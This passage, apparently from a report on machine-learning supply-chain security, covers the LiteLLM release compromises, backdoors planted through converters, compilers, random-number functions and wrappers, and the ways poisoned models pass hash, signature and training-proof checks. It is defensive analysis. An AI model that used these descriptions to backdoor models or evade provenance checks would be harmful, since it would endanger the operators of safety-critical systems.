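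Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), while NHS Digital (2026) gives a window of almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

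The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. According to a company statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), the image used a fixed list of package versions, so it didn't fetch the compromised ones.

The second attack, in October 2026, went further because the attacker took over the official release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May, an employee accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public code repository. The company quickly noticed and removed the key from view, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to get into the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then ran jobs on the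 company's build system to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers.

A release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a device in the office, to approve it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker first tried to get a malicious change to the release process approved in the usual way and, when that failed, used the owner's token to switch off the protections. The pipeline now took its source code from an impostor, "Berri-AI", instead of "BerriAI". The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

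The stricter approval rule might not have stopped this. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed the rule, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM became aware of the problem nearly an hour later, and PyPI blocked the release at 13:23. This time the matching Docker images were malicious too, including those users got when they requested the "stable" version. LiteLLM had dealt with the images by 14:20.

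Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the official pipeline built and signed the release. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but could not have learned from the signature that somebody else was operating it. A build attestation that named the source repository might have revealed the extra hyphen to anyone who looked closely.

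The malware looked for SSH keys, cloud passwords, browser passwords and the secrets that build systems use. At a company that trains learned controllers, these credentials may well give access to the datasets and finished weights. If the company keeps its signing key among its build secrets, the attacker gets that too.

An hour or two sounds short, but automated build systems install packages all day. If a malicious version is available for w hours and a system installs the newest version k times a day at random moments, the chance that it picks up the malicious one is

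$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{24}\right)^{k}$$

The October release was on PyPI for 1.7 hours, so a team would have had about a 7% chance of installing it with one installation a day, and about a 77% chance with 20. A team that installs only versions it has already checked avoids this risk but gets security fixes later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads by the security company Wiz. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

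That suggests the attacker mainly wanted free access to expensive models, much as the Ultralytics attackers wanted free computing power. None of these accounts describes anyone changing a customer's training data or weights, but they show that ordinary criminals can get the access needed to do so without finding a flaw in the machine-learning system itself.

### Tools that change what a model does

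An attacker who controls the tools that process a model after training can compromise it without changing the original weights. A converter, for instance, rewrites the model in a smaller or different form, so a malicious converter could write different weights into the new version. In the quantisation experiments described earlier, by contrast, the attacker prepared the original weights and an ordinary converter activated the backdoor.

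A compiler is in a similar position. It translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or reorder calculations to make them faster. The compiled model's outputs usually differ slightly from the original's because of rounding, so engineers accept small discrepancies. An attacker who controls the compiler could exploit that tolerance by adding a small error to every output. The attacker could also make the compiled model respond to a trigger. Comparing the two versions on ordinary scenes would miss this, as acceptance tests miss other backdoors, because those scenes don't contain the trigger.

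Attackers can target random-number generators, which some models depend on heavily. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With some settings, the starting noise and the user's text completely determine the picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical malicious package that replaces the function supplying the noise, so that the model always starts from a pattern the attacker has chosen.

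When the user typed the exact text the attacker had prepared for, the model reproduced the attacker's picture perfectly in all 100 trials, on three versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. The pictures got past an automatic safety filter 98% to 100% of the time. With other text, the attacker had much less control. Similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated noise. The weights file stayed identical to the official one.

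The attack evades checks of the weights, but comparing the installed packages with clean copies could reveal the altered function. A user who asked for several pictures and kept getting the same one could also detect it. You et al. therefore overstate their case when they call the attack "inherently undetectable". The proposed defence, taking the noise from a quantum device, removes the weakness this attack exploits but leaves the attacker's code running in the same program, where it could do other harm.

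A runway detector normally uses no random numbers in flight. Training uses them, typically to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples, but You and colleagues tested only image generation.

An attacker can reach a controller more directly through the code around a model. This code includes wrappers, the scripts that prepare a model's input and process its output. Arif and colleagues altered the wrappers of 15 language and vision-language systems so that, when a hidden condition was met, the wrapper changed the answer after the model had produced it. The condition was split between the script and a settings file. The attack needed no access to the weights or the training data.

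A runway detector also needs code to turn the network's raw output into a box on the image. Someone who edited that code could move the box by a few pixels while the weights still matched their official hash. Errors of this kind barely changed the standard accuracy score that Zouzou and colleagues used. A manufacturer therefore has to test the compiled model and its surrounding code together on the flight hardware, and needs evidence that the tools are reliable, which safety standards call tool qualification. Testing could catch a shift in every box if it measured where the edges were, but would probably miss a shift that happened only at a particular airport.

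## What hashes and signatures prove about a dataset or model file

A manufacturer can use hashes and signatures to establish who published a file of weights and that the file hasn't changed since its release, but can't tell whether the file is safe by inspecting it. The mathematics behind these checks is very reliable, but attackers get around them by tampering with a file before the publisher signs it or by taking over the publisher's account. Often nobody runs the checks, so attackers don't need to get around them.

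### Checksums and hashes

Failing disks and interrupted downloads can damage a file. To catch this, many file formats include a checksum such as a CRC (cyclic redundancy check), a short number calculated from the contents. PyTorch's usual model files, for example, are ZIP archives, which store a 32-bit CRC for each item inside. Random damage has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit CRC unchanged.

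A CRC doesn't stop an attacker, because someone who has altered the weights can easily run the calculation in reverse to find four extra bytes that restore the original CRC.

A cryptographic hash is designed to make it infeasible to swap a file for a different one with the same hash. SHA-256, the most widely used, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties of a sound hash function: it is hard to find a file that produces a given hash, and hard to find two files that produce the same hash. An outsider would need around 2²⁵⁶ guesses to replace a published file without changing its SHA-256 hash, far more than any computer could make.

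The second property matters when the supplier is dishonest. A supplier with two files that share a hash could submit the harmless one for audit and ship the other. Researchers have been able to make such pairs for the older hash function MD5 since 2004, so a manufacturer shouldn't accept MD5 hashes as evidence.

Checking a file's hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace the hash as well. Publishers often list the hash beside the download link, and someone who has broken into the publisher's account can change both the file and the hash.

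### Checking one image out of a million

A single hash of a whole dataset reveals that something has changed but not what, and checking it requires the whole dataset. The publisher could instead provide a list with a hash for every image. For 1,048,576 images, at 32 bytes per hash, the list would be about 33.6 megabytes, and checking even one image would require a trustworthy copy of the list.

A Merkle tree reduces what the checker needs to a single trusted hash and a short proof. The publisher hashes each image, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair:

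$$h_{\text{parent}} = H\big(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}}\big)$$

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. Each round halves the number of hashes. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, one hash, the root, remains after 20 rounds. It depends on every image in the dataset.

To prove that an image belongs to the dataset, the publisher supplies the hash that was paired with the image's own hash, then the hash that was paired with the result, and so on up the tree. The proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The checker hashes the image, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and compares the final value with the root. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. For the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0, the proof would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

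The tree protects only what the publisher puts into the bottom row. Dahme, whose experiment relabelled trucks as cars, proposes including the label:

$$\ell_i = H\big(\text{id}_i \,\|\, \text{label}_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{recording}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{spectrogram}}\big)$$

With this formula, changing one truck's label to "car" changes the root, so the training program can abort before training begins. Dahme also lists hashing the spectrogram files as a way to catch flipped labels. Those hashes alone can't catch them, because the attack in the experiment left the spectrograms unchanged.

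Training programs shuffle the examples and often mix data from several suppliers, which makes it awkward to check the data during training. Gan and Ghodsi instead use a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of individual examples, so their order doesn't matter. The program keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the signed value after one pass through the data. By then the model has trained on any altered examples, so if the values differ, the developer would have to discard that run. Gan and Ghodsi describe hashing an image's pixels but don't mention its label. If the hash doesn't cover the label, their check would miss an attack like Dahme's.

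A supplier may also want to answer questions about a confidential dataset without revealing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified Merkle tree that lets the supplier prove that a particular item is or isn't in the committed set, while hiding the others. Building the tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. If an image source turned out to be poisoned, a manufacturer could ask whether specific images from it were in the supplier's set.

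### Tying a file to a name

A digital signature protects the hash itself. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and releases the public one. Signing combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a short value, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if the file has changed by even one bit. An encrypted web connection protects a model only during the download, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

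A public key is just a number, so the user also needs to know whose it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service originally built for software, connects keys to ordinary login accounts. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The publisher's signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the account.
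3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that account. The certificate typically lasts 10 minutes.
4. The program hashes the model's files and signs the result.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, which returns proof that it has recorded them.
6. The publisher posts the signature, certificate and proof beside the model. Nobody needs the private key again, so the program can delete it.

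A user who downloads the model hashes it again and checks the signature, the certificate and the log's proof. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, which in Sigstore's tool means giving both the account and the login provider. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a tampered model with a new account and the model would pass the checks.

The log is a Merkle tree that the operator can add to but can't quietly rewrite. Suppose an attacker controls a model hub and wants to send a backdoored detector to one aircraft manufacturer and the genuine one to everyone else. The substitute needs a signature in the publisher's name, and that signature has to appear in the public log, where the publisher can find an entry it didn't make. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this also makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model secretly in the company's name. The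 log doesn't block the release, though, and detection depends on the publisher monitoring the log.

If every check passes, the user knows that the file contains exactly the bytes the key-holder signed. The certificate shows that the key-holder could log in to a particular account at the time, and the log shows that the signature is on public record. These checks don't show whether the labels are right or the model is free of backdoors.

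### Designs for datasets and models

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft, proposed a system called VAMP in 2021. VAMP adapts an earlier Microsoft design for authenticating news photographs and videos. Each dataset, program and model gets a manifest, a signed record containing its hashes and a description. A model's manifest can link to the manifests of its training data and base model. VAMP also writes the manifests, or their hashes, to a public ledger that preserves the order in which they arrived, so a user doesn't have to trust the signer's clock.

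VAMP can check data during training by storing a hash for each minibatch, the small group of examples that a program processes together. Developers usually choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the publisher would have to store a separate set of hashes for every size they might try. A Merkle tree with one entry per example avoids the need for these separate sets.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) also started with photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and applies the coalition's signed records, called Content Credentials, to datasets and models. A dataset of many files gets one top-level record that lists the files and their hashes. A fine-tuned model's record lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The guidance doesn't yet cover products that combine several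 models.

C2PA recommends separate records for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or the order in which it is used for training. These records would show whether someone had moved images between the sets after signing, but not whether a supplier had trained on the test images without changing the files.

The design that model hubs are now adopting comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), whose members include Google and NVIDIA. Its signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format two months later. A separate file holds a hash for every file in the release and one signature over the whole list, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can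 sign through Sigstore, with a company's own certificates, with a certificate they issued to themselves, or with a key without a certificate. With the last two, the user has to find out whose key it is.

The list can include settings files and datasets as well as weights, but only if the publisher adds them. Arif and colleagues, who attacked models through the scripts around them, found that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings files. They say that signing the entire release, and checking it when the model runs, would stop their attack. Doing so would stop an attacker who alters the scripts after signing, but a publisher could still sign a release whose scripts were already malicious.

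### The cost on large files

Hashing takes nearly all the time, because the program has to read every byte. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Their program splits large files into one-gigabyte pieces, hashes the pieces in parallel, and then hashes the list of those hashes.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
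| Mistral-7B | 27 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

The times jump between the second and third rows because the larger models no longer fit in memory and the disk becomes the bottleneck. The times for the smaller models are probably too low for a fresh download, since the server could read parts of those files from memory. Signing itself added about half a second, mostly spent contacting the log. Checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing and didn't need an internet connection.

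Gan and Ghodsi argue that ordinary hashing is too slow to repeat every time a model loads. On their machine, hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, took up to 26 seconds, compared with 34 seconds to save it. Moving the work to a graphics processor made SHA3 hashing up to 269 times faster. The gain on the same machine was only 1.1 to 30 times for SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for. Their baseline also hashed the model sequentially, and Meiklejohn and colleagues' results suggest that splitting the file would recover much of the lost time without a graphics processor.

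A runway detector with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes at full precision. A laptop can hash a file that size in a fraction of a second, so the manufacturer can check the hash every time the system starts.

### Who signs and who checks

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the site's models used the feature. PyPI had a similar experience with optional signatures and removed support for them in 2023, partly because many were unverifiable. Offering signing evidently isn't enough to get large numbers of publishers to use it. Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, requires signatures.

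NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format, and HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. Checking signatures is less established than signing models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users who download the NVIDIA models still have to check the signatures by hand. Red Hat distributes a tool that checks signatures automatically before a model starts, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled.

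Dataset signing is further behind than model signing. The OpenSSF format can already list dataset files, but Google (2025) described extending signing to datasets as a future goal. A manufacturer may therefore find a signed base model but have to fine-tune it on unsigned public data.

Users can also let the hub check the signature and rely on a "verified" mark on the model's page. This is convenient, but it doesn't protect against a compromised hub, since an attacker who can replace the model can probably add the mark.

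### How a tampered file passes

Hashes and signatures can't reveal poison added before signing, so a runway misplaced in LARD before then would pass every check. Stokes and colleagues overlooked this when they wrote that, once hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". Their system detects only changes made after the manifest is created.

Signing data at the sensor has a similar limit. A signature can't expose a backdoor trigger that is a physical object, such as a mug or a traffic cone, because the camera signs a genuine picture of it. C2PA suggests that a signature traceable to the device does give some assurance that an input isn't part of an attempt to extract the model.

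Someone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures until the owner notices. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, but an attacker who takes over the login account can obtain a new certificate within minutes. Cornelißen reported such a case in October 2026, when LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

Making signing easier can also make such theft more useful to attackers. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, and that some maintainers can change hundreds of models. They also suggest that hubs confirm publishers' identities themselves and sign uploads by default. If hubs did this, a stolen hub token might be enough to get a tampered model signed in the publisher's name.

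*signing is for the bad days* (2026) describes designs that assume part of the system is already compromised. One of them, The Update Framework, divides authority among several keys and keeps the most important ones offline, so that stealing one key isn't enough.

An attacker may be able to impersonate a publisher by using a similar name, without stealing anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite models on Hugging Face that imitated those of well-known organisations. An imitator's signature is valid for the imitator's own account, so it protects only users who know the exact account to expect. If a publisher's email address belongs to a domain that later expires, whoever buys the domain may also be able to receive its mail and sign under the old address. This would apply the expired-domain attack on image datasets to signatures.

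A signature remains valid after the file it covers is out of date. A hub could send a manufacturer last year's dataset, with errors that its makers have since corrected, and the signature check would pass. *signing is for the bad days* describes 2016 research on Git, the system most developers use to track code, in which a hostile server could steer users to a vulnerable version even though every change was signed. To prevent this, the user needs a trustworthy statement of which version is current.

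Files can also change after the check. Gan and Ghodsi point to an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models, and they recommend checking a model each time it loads, not only when it is downloaded.

Some legitimate changes to a model break the link to its original signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning alters the weights, so the developer has to sign again, and that signing arrangements become complicated when several companies contribute parts. Quantisation also breaks the link. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that model makers sign the full-precision weights, while many people run a smaller copy that a third party has converted. A dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy, and neither that signature nor the model maker's connects the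 copy to the original. A manufacturer that converts the signed weights itself at least avoids relying on an unknown converter.

Aircraft and medical devices stay in service for a long time, and Dahme argues that the signatures on their training records should last too. A large quantum computer could break today's common signature methods, allowing someone to forge old records. Dahme therefore proposes ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist such computers. A public log would also help, because a forger could put an old date on a signature but couldn't insert it into a log whose earlier root hashes other people had already saved.

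### When harmless changes fail the check

A hash can't distinguish poisoning from harmless edits. If a website shrinks, recompresses or watermarks a photograph, the hash changes completely. This matters little for LARD, which its makers distribute as finished files. For datasets published as lists of links, strict checking can reject many usable images.

Carlini and colleagues found that over 40% of the images in LAION-400M had changed. A download tool that rejected every changed image would lose that much of the dataset, and probably very few of the rejected images would be malicious. The tool would also reject more images as websites changed, so two teams that downloaded the dataset a year apart would train on different images.

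A looser check could compare what the images look like instead of their exact bytes. It would accept a resized photograph, but it might also accept clean-label poison. Gan and Ghodsi's method hashes the decoded pixels, which is stricter than comparing appearance but looser than comparing bytes. It would accept a losslessly recompressed file but not a smaller copy.

The maintainers could avoid the trade-off by hosting the images, but they published links instead because of copyright and storage costs. A manufacturer with a much smaller dataset can download the images once, review them, and keep its own hashed copy. Later changes to the websites won't affect that copy, but the hashes can be used to detect only changes made after the download, not poison that was already in the images.

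### Whether signing only moves the trust

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for signing every model before it goes on a hub. They write that attackers are already exploiting the lack of protection and that the measured overhead of signing is low. They consider three objections: that supply-chain attacks aren't the most urgent problem with open models, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. To the objection about changing tools, they reply that hubs can do the signing, so developers don't have to build it into every training framework.

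The more serious objection is that a signature only moves trust from the file to the signer. In the comments on LWN's *The Linux Foundation's "sigstore" project* (2021), one reader cited SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed a malicious update because it carried a valid signature, and asked whether more signing would create a false sense of trust. Another replied that leaving software unsigned wouldn't have prevented the attack either, since few customers have the time or skill to examine an update bit by bit.

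Both readers have a point, and Chainguard's *How to make package signing useful* suggests that they disagree partly about what signing means. Critics tend to mean a signature that links a file to a person or key, while supporters often mean signed statements about how the file was built, which would give users more to judge it by. Meiklejohn and colleagues concede that a model signature alone reveals nothing about what the model does or how it was produced. They also warn that transparency measures could become a box-ticking exercise.

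Moving trust to the signer still helps, because the hub, the mirrors and the storage providers can then no longer alter the file unnoticed. If DEEL-AI signed LARD, a manufacturer could download either the official copy or the duplicate on Hugging Face and check whether it matched what DEEL-AI had released.

Signatures also help after an attack. If a supplier discovers that somebody misused its account for three days, a manufacturer with signed files and a public log can identify which installed models were signed during that time and withdraw them. Without those records, the manufacturer might have to suspect everything the supplier ever sent.

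## Proving which data and which process produced a model

A signature shows who published a file of weights, but the publisher may have trained on images it never mentioned or edited the weights afterwards. A cautious buyer would want proof that the weights came from the stated dataset and training procedure. Independent parties can check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but if they repeat a training run with the training software's usual settings, the hashes won't match even if the supplier is honest.

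### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Computers round most numbers after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, where swapping the last two numbers changes the final bit of the 16-bit result. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order of addition can depend on the chip's design and on which threads finish first. Tiny differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

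Most machine learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which makes repeated training runs on the same machine produce the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but three types of GPU gave three different models. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the problem when they say that two runs on the same infrastructure produce different weights, because this is only the default behavior. A buyer who has the supplier's data, code and settings, and the same type of GPU, could rerun a small detector's training and compare the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the supplier's.

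Determinism slows training down. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) reports a throughput loss of up to 38% for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to each other. Its alternative method rounds partial results to a shared grid of whole numbers, so they add up to the same total in any order, and runs about as fast as the best nondeterministic version. The overall loss is smaller because attention is only part of the work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overall loss of 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs.

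Reproducing a training run exactly is harder on different hardware. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer computes with extra precision, rounds after each layer, and logs the rounding direction whenever a value is close to a rounding boundary. An auditor using another type of GPU follows the logged directions and gets the same weights. The method worked for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and a small language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

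Each step of the image classifier's training added 96 megabytes of logs, so 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64 would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step. A dishonest trainer could choose among the close calls to get a model it preferred, but every candidate would still come from the agreed data. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the trainer can't use these choices to plant a backdoor of its choosing, though they leave open what else it might achieve with them.

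### A model whose every step anyone can replay

The other approach is to fix the order of every calculation on all hardware. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library, RepOps, that does this. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Besides fixing the order of addition, the library sets one rule each for combining multiplication with addition, handling numbers very close to zero and generating random numbers, because chips differ in how they do these too. The training data arrives in the same order regardless of how many machines are used.

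The team released the data, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every 100th step, and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU and check that the result matches bit for bit. Training took about 28 days on 48 GPUs, about five times slower than with optimised standard software. A fivefold slowdown would probably be acceptable for a small runway detector.

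*Hawkeye* (2026) imitates NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic exactly on a CPU, without changing the training software. It matched the GPU's result in every test on large matrices. An auditor would need to know which GPU the supplier used and to reproduce the operations other than matrix multiplication.

Replaying all of Open-1B's 80,957 steps on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If auditors replay a random fraction f of the steps and the supplier tampered with m of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

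$$P = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

Auditors who replay 1% of the training steps would have a 92% chance of catching a supplier that put one poisoned document into each of 250 steps, but only a 1% chance if the supplier put all 250 into one step, where they would easily fit. Nobody has shown that a backdoor taught in a single step would last, but a supplier could also edit the weights directly between two steps. A buyer worried about backdoors therefore needs auditors to cover every step.

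A full rerun also lets a judge settle a dispute with little computation. In the procedure that Srivastava and colleagues adapted, the trainer and auditor each build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, the trainer and auditor work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where their hashes differ, which takes about 17 comparisons for 80,957 checkpoints. The judge then has to rerun only the part of the training just before that checkpoint.

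### Signed records of the training run

If the buyer can't rerun the training, the next best evidence is a statement from the system that ran it. Two open frameworks developed for ordinary software define such statements. With in-toto, whoever performs a step signs a list of its input and output files and their hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and grades how well the build system protects that record from tampering.

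For a runway detector, the attestation would list the hashes of the dataset, the base model, the training script, the settings and the finished weights. The buyer would check the signature and confirm that the output of each step is the input of the next. This takes little more work than hashing the files.

Whoever controls the training system also controls the contents of the record it signs. An intruder could add poisoned images in memory after the program has hashed the dataset, and the system would still sign a record naming the clean dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only "relocate" the problem from the model to whoever signs the record.

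Nobody can reconstruct the record later from the finished weights, so a buyer needs to ask for it before training begins. Cesarano and Monperrus also doubt that these frameworks can represent a model's full ancestry when it spans several companies. A merged model, for example, may combine two suppliers' adapters, each trained on a different dataset.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is easier to produce because it only lists the components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats, began with software and now have fields for models and datasets. If someone finds poisoned data in a public dataset, a manufacturer with complete lists can look up every model that used that dataset. The US government's 2021 minimum requirements for ordinary software cover details such as each component's supplier, name and version, but not training data.

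*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much suppliers disclose. The study used an open-source tool to build a CycloneDX file from the public page of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.70.

| Information | Share of models |
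|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

Even the average score is inflated, because the tool fills in the required fields itself. It also gave 99.99% of the models a description, which was nearly always placeholder text. But the tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible because model pages commonly include one.

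The dataset figure matters most here because it means that for about three in five models, the buyer can't learn which data the supplier claims to have used. Even when the list names a dataset, that is only the supplier's claim. The supplier could leave out a second dataset, and nothing in the file would reveal it. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the datasets. This prevents later edits, but the buyer still has to trust the system that ran the tool.

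### Saved checkpoints and forged histories

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to check the training itself without repeating all of it. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks some segments, reruns each from its opening checkpoint, and tests whether

$$\|W_i' - W_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here W_i is the checkpoint the trainer recorded at the end of segment i, and W_i′ is the verifier's own result. The tolerance ε allows for slight differences between honest reruns. Saving frequent checkpoints takes a lot of storage. Srivastava and colleagues report 2.78 gigabytes per step for their small language model, compared with about 20 megabytes for their rounding logs.

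The tolerance makes forgery possible. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes attacks in which the forger starts with the finished weights, invents a series of checkpoints leading to them, then constructs data or training settings that seem to explain each checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) covers forged histories that pass verification even though they contain updates no honest training could produce.

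Researchers first studied data forging attacks as a way to steal credit for someone else's model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery can also make a model appear never to have trained on certain examples. A supplier could train on poisoned images and show the buyer a training history that omits them.

A buyer could prevent some of these attacks by limiting what the forger can change. The one in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) works only if the forger can modify the dataset, so it should fail if the buyer already holds the dataset's hash. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that the trainer commit to its settings and data batches before training begins, so that a forger can't choose them by working backwards from the final weights. This approach doesn't easily extend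 to reinforcement learning, because a controller training in a simulator generates its data during training.

A supplier could still commit to clean data, train on other data, and rely on the tolerance ε to hide the difference. Bit-for-bit replay prevents this by setting ε to zero.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that combines several tests. The verifier gets the full training record, reruns a few segments, and looks for suspicious jumps in the weights and validation error. Other tests take little enough compute to run on every segment. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method relies on models briefly overfitting to what they have just seen. A checkpoint should then do slightly better on the examples the trainer says it has just used than on similar examples from later in the run. If it doesn't, the trainer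 probably used other data.

This makes it harder for a supplier to claim a dataset it never used, but a few hundred extra examples would barely change the pattern. Donaghy and colleagues raise the same objection and also apply it to proof-of-learning. Srivastava and colleagues add that brief overfitting may not always occur and that the method works only for supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer. The supplier also has to show the verifier its data and checkpoints.

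### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove a statement about a computation while keeping the inputs secret. The supplier first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that bind it to a dataset and a set of weights. It then proves that running the stated training algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed weights. The buyer checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

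Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main building blocks. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the result is a long sum of products. To prove that such a sum equals v, that is,

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x) = v,$$

the supplier and verifier go through n short rounds. In each one, the verifier sends a random number and the supplier has to answer consistently with everything it has said so far. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim has almost no chance of surviving them all. For functions that aren't simple sums, the supplier proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

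The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because the supplier must redo the training in a form of exact arithmetic that runs poorly on GPUs and account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of adapter training on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on a single GPU only because the program processes the layers one at a time.

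Published systems differ in the models they handle and in how much of the training they prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) trained an image classifier and combined the proofs of all the steps into one 1.36-megabyte proof, which takes about a tenth of a second to check however long the training lasted. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) did much the same for a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. *zkDL* (2023) reports the fastest proofs of full training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover only the training of an adapter and treat the base model as fixed.

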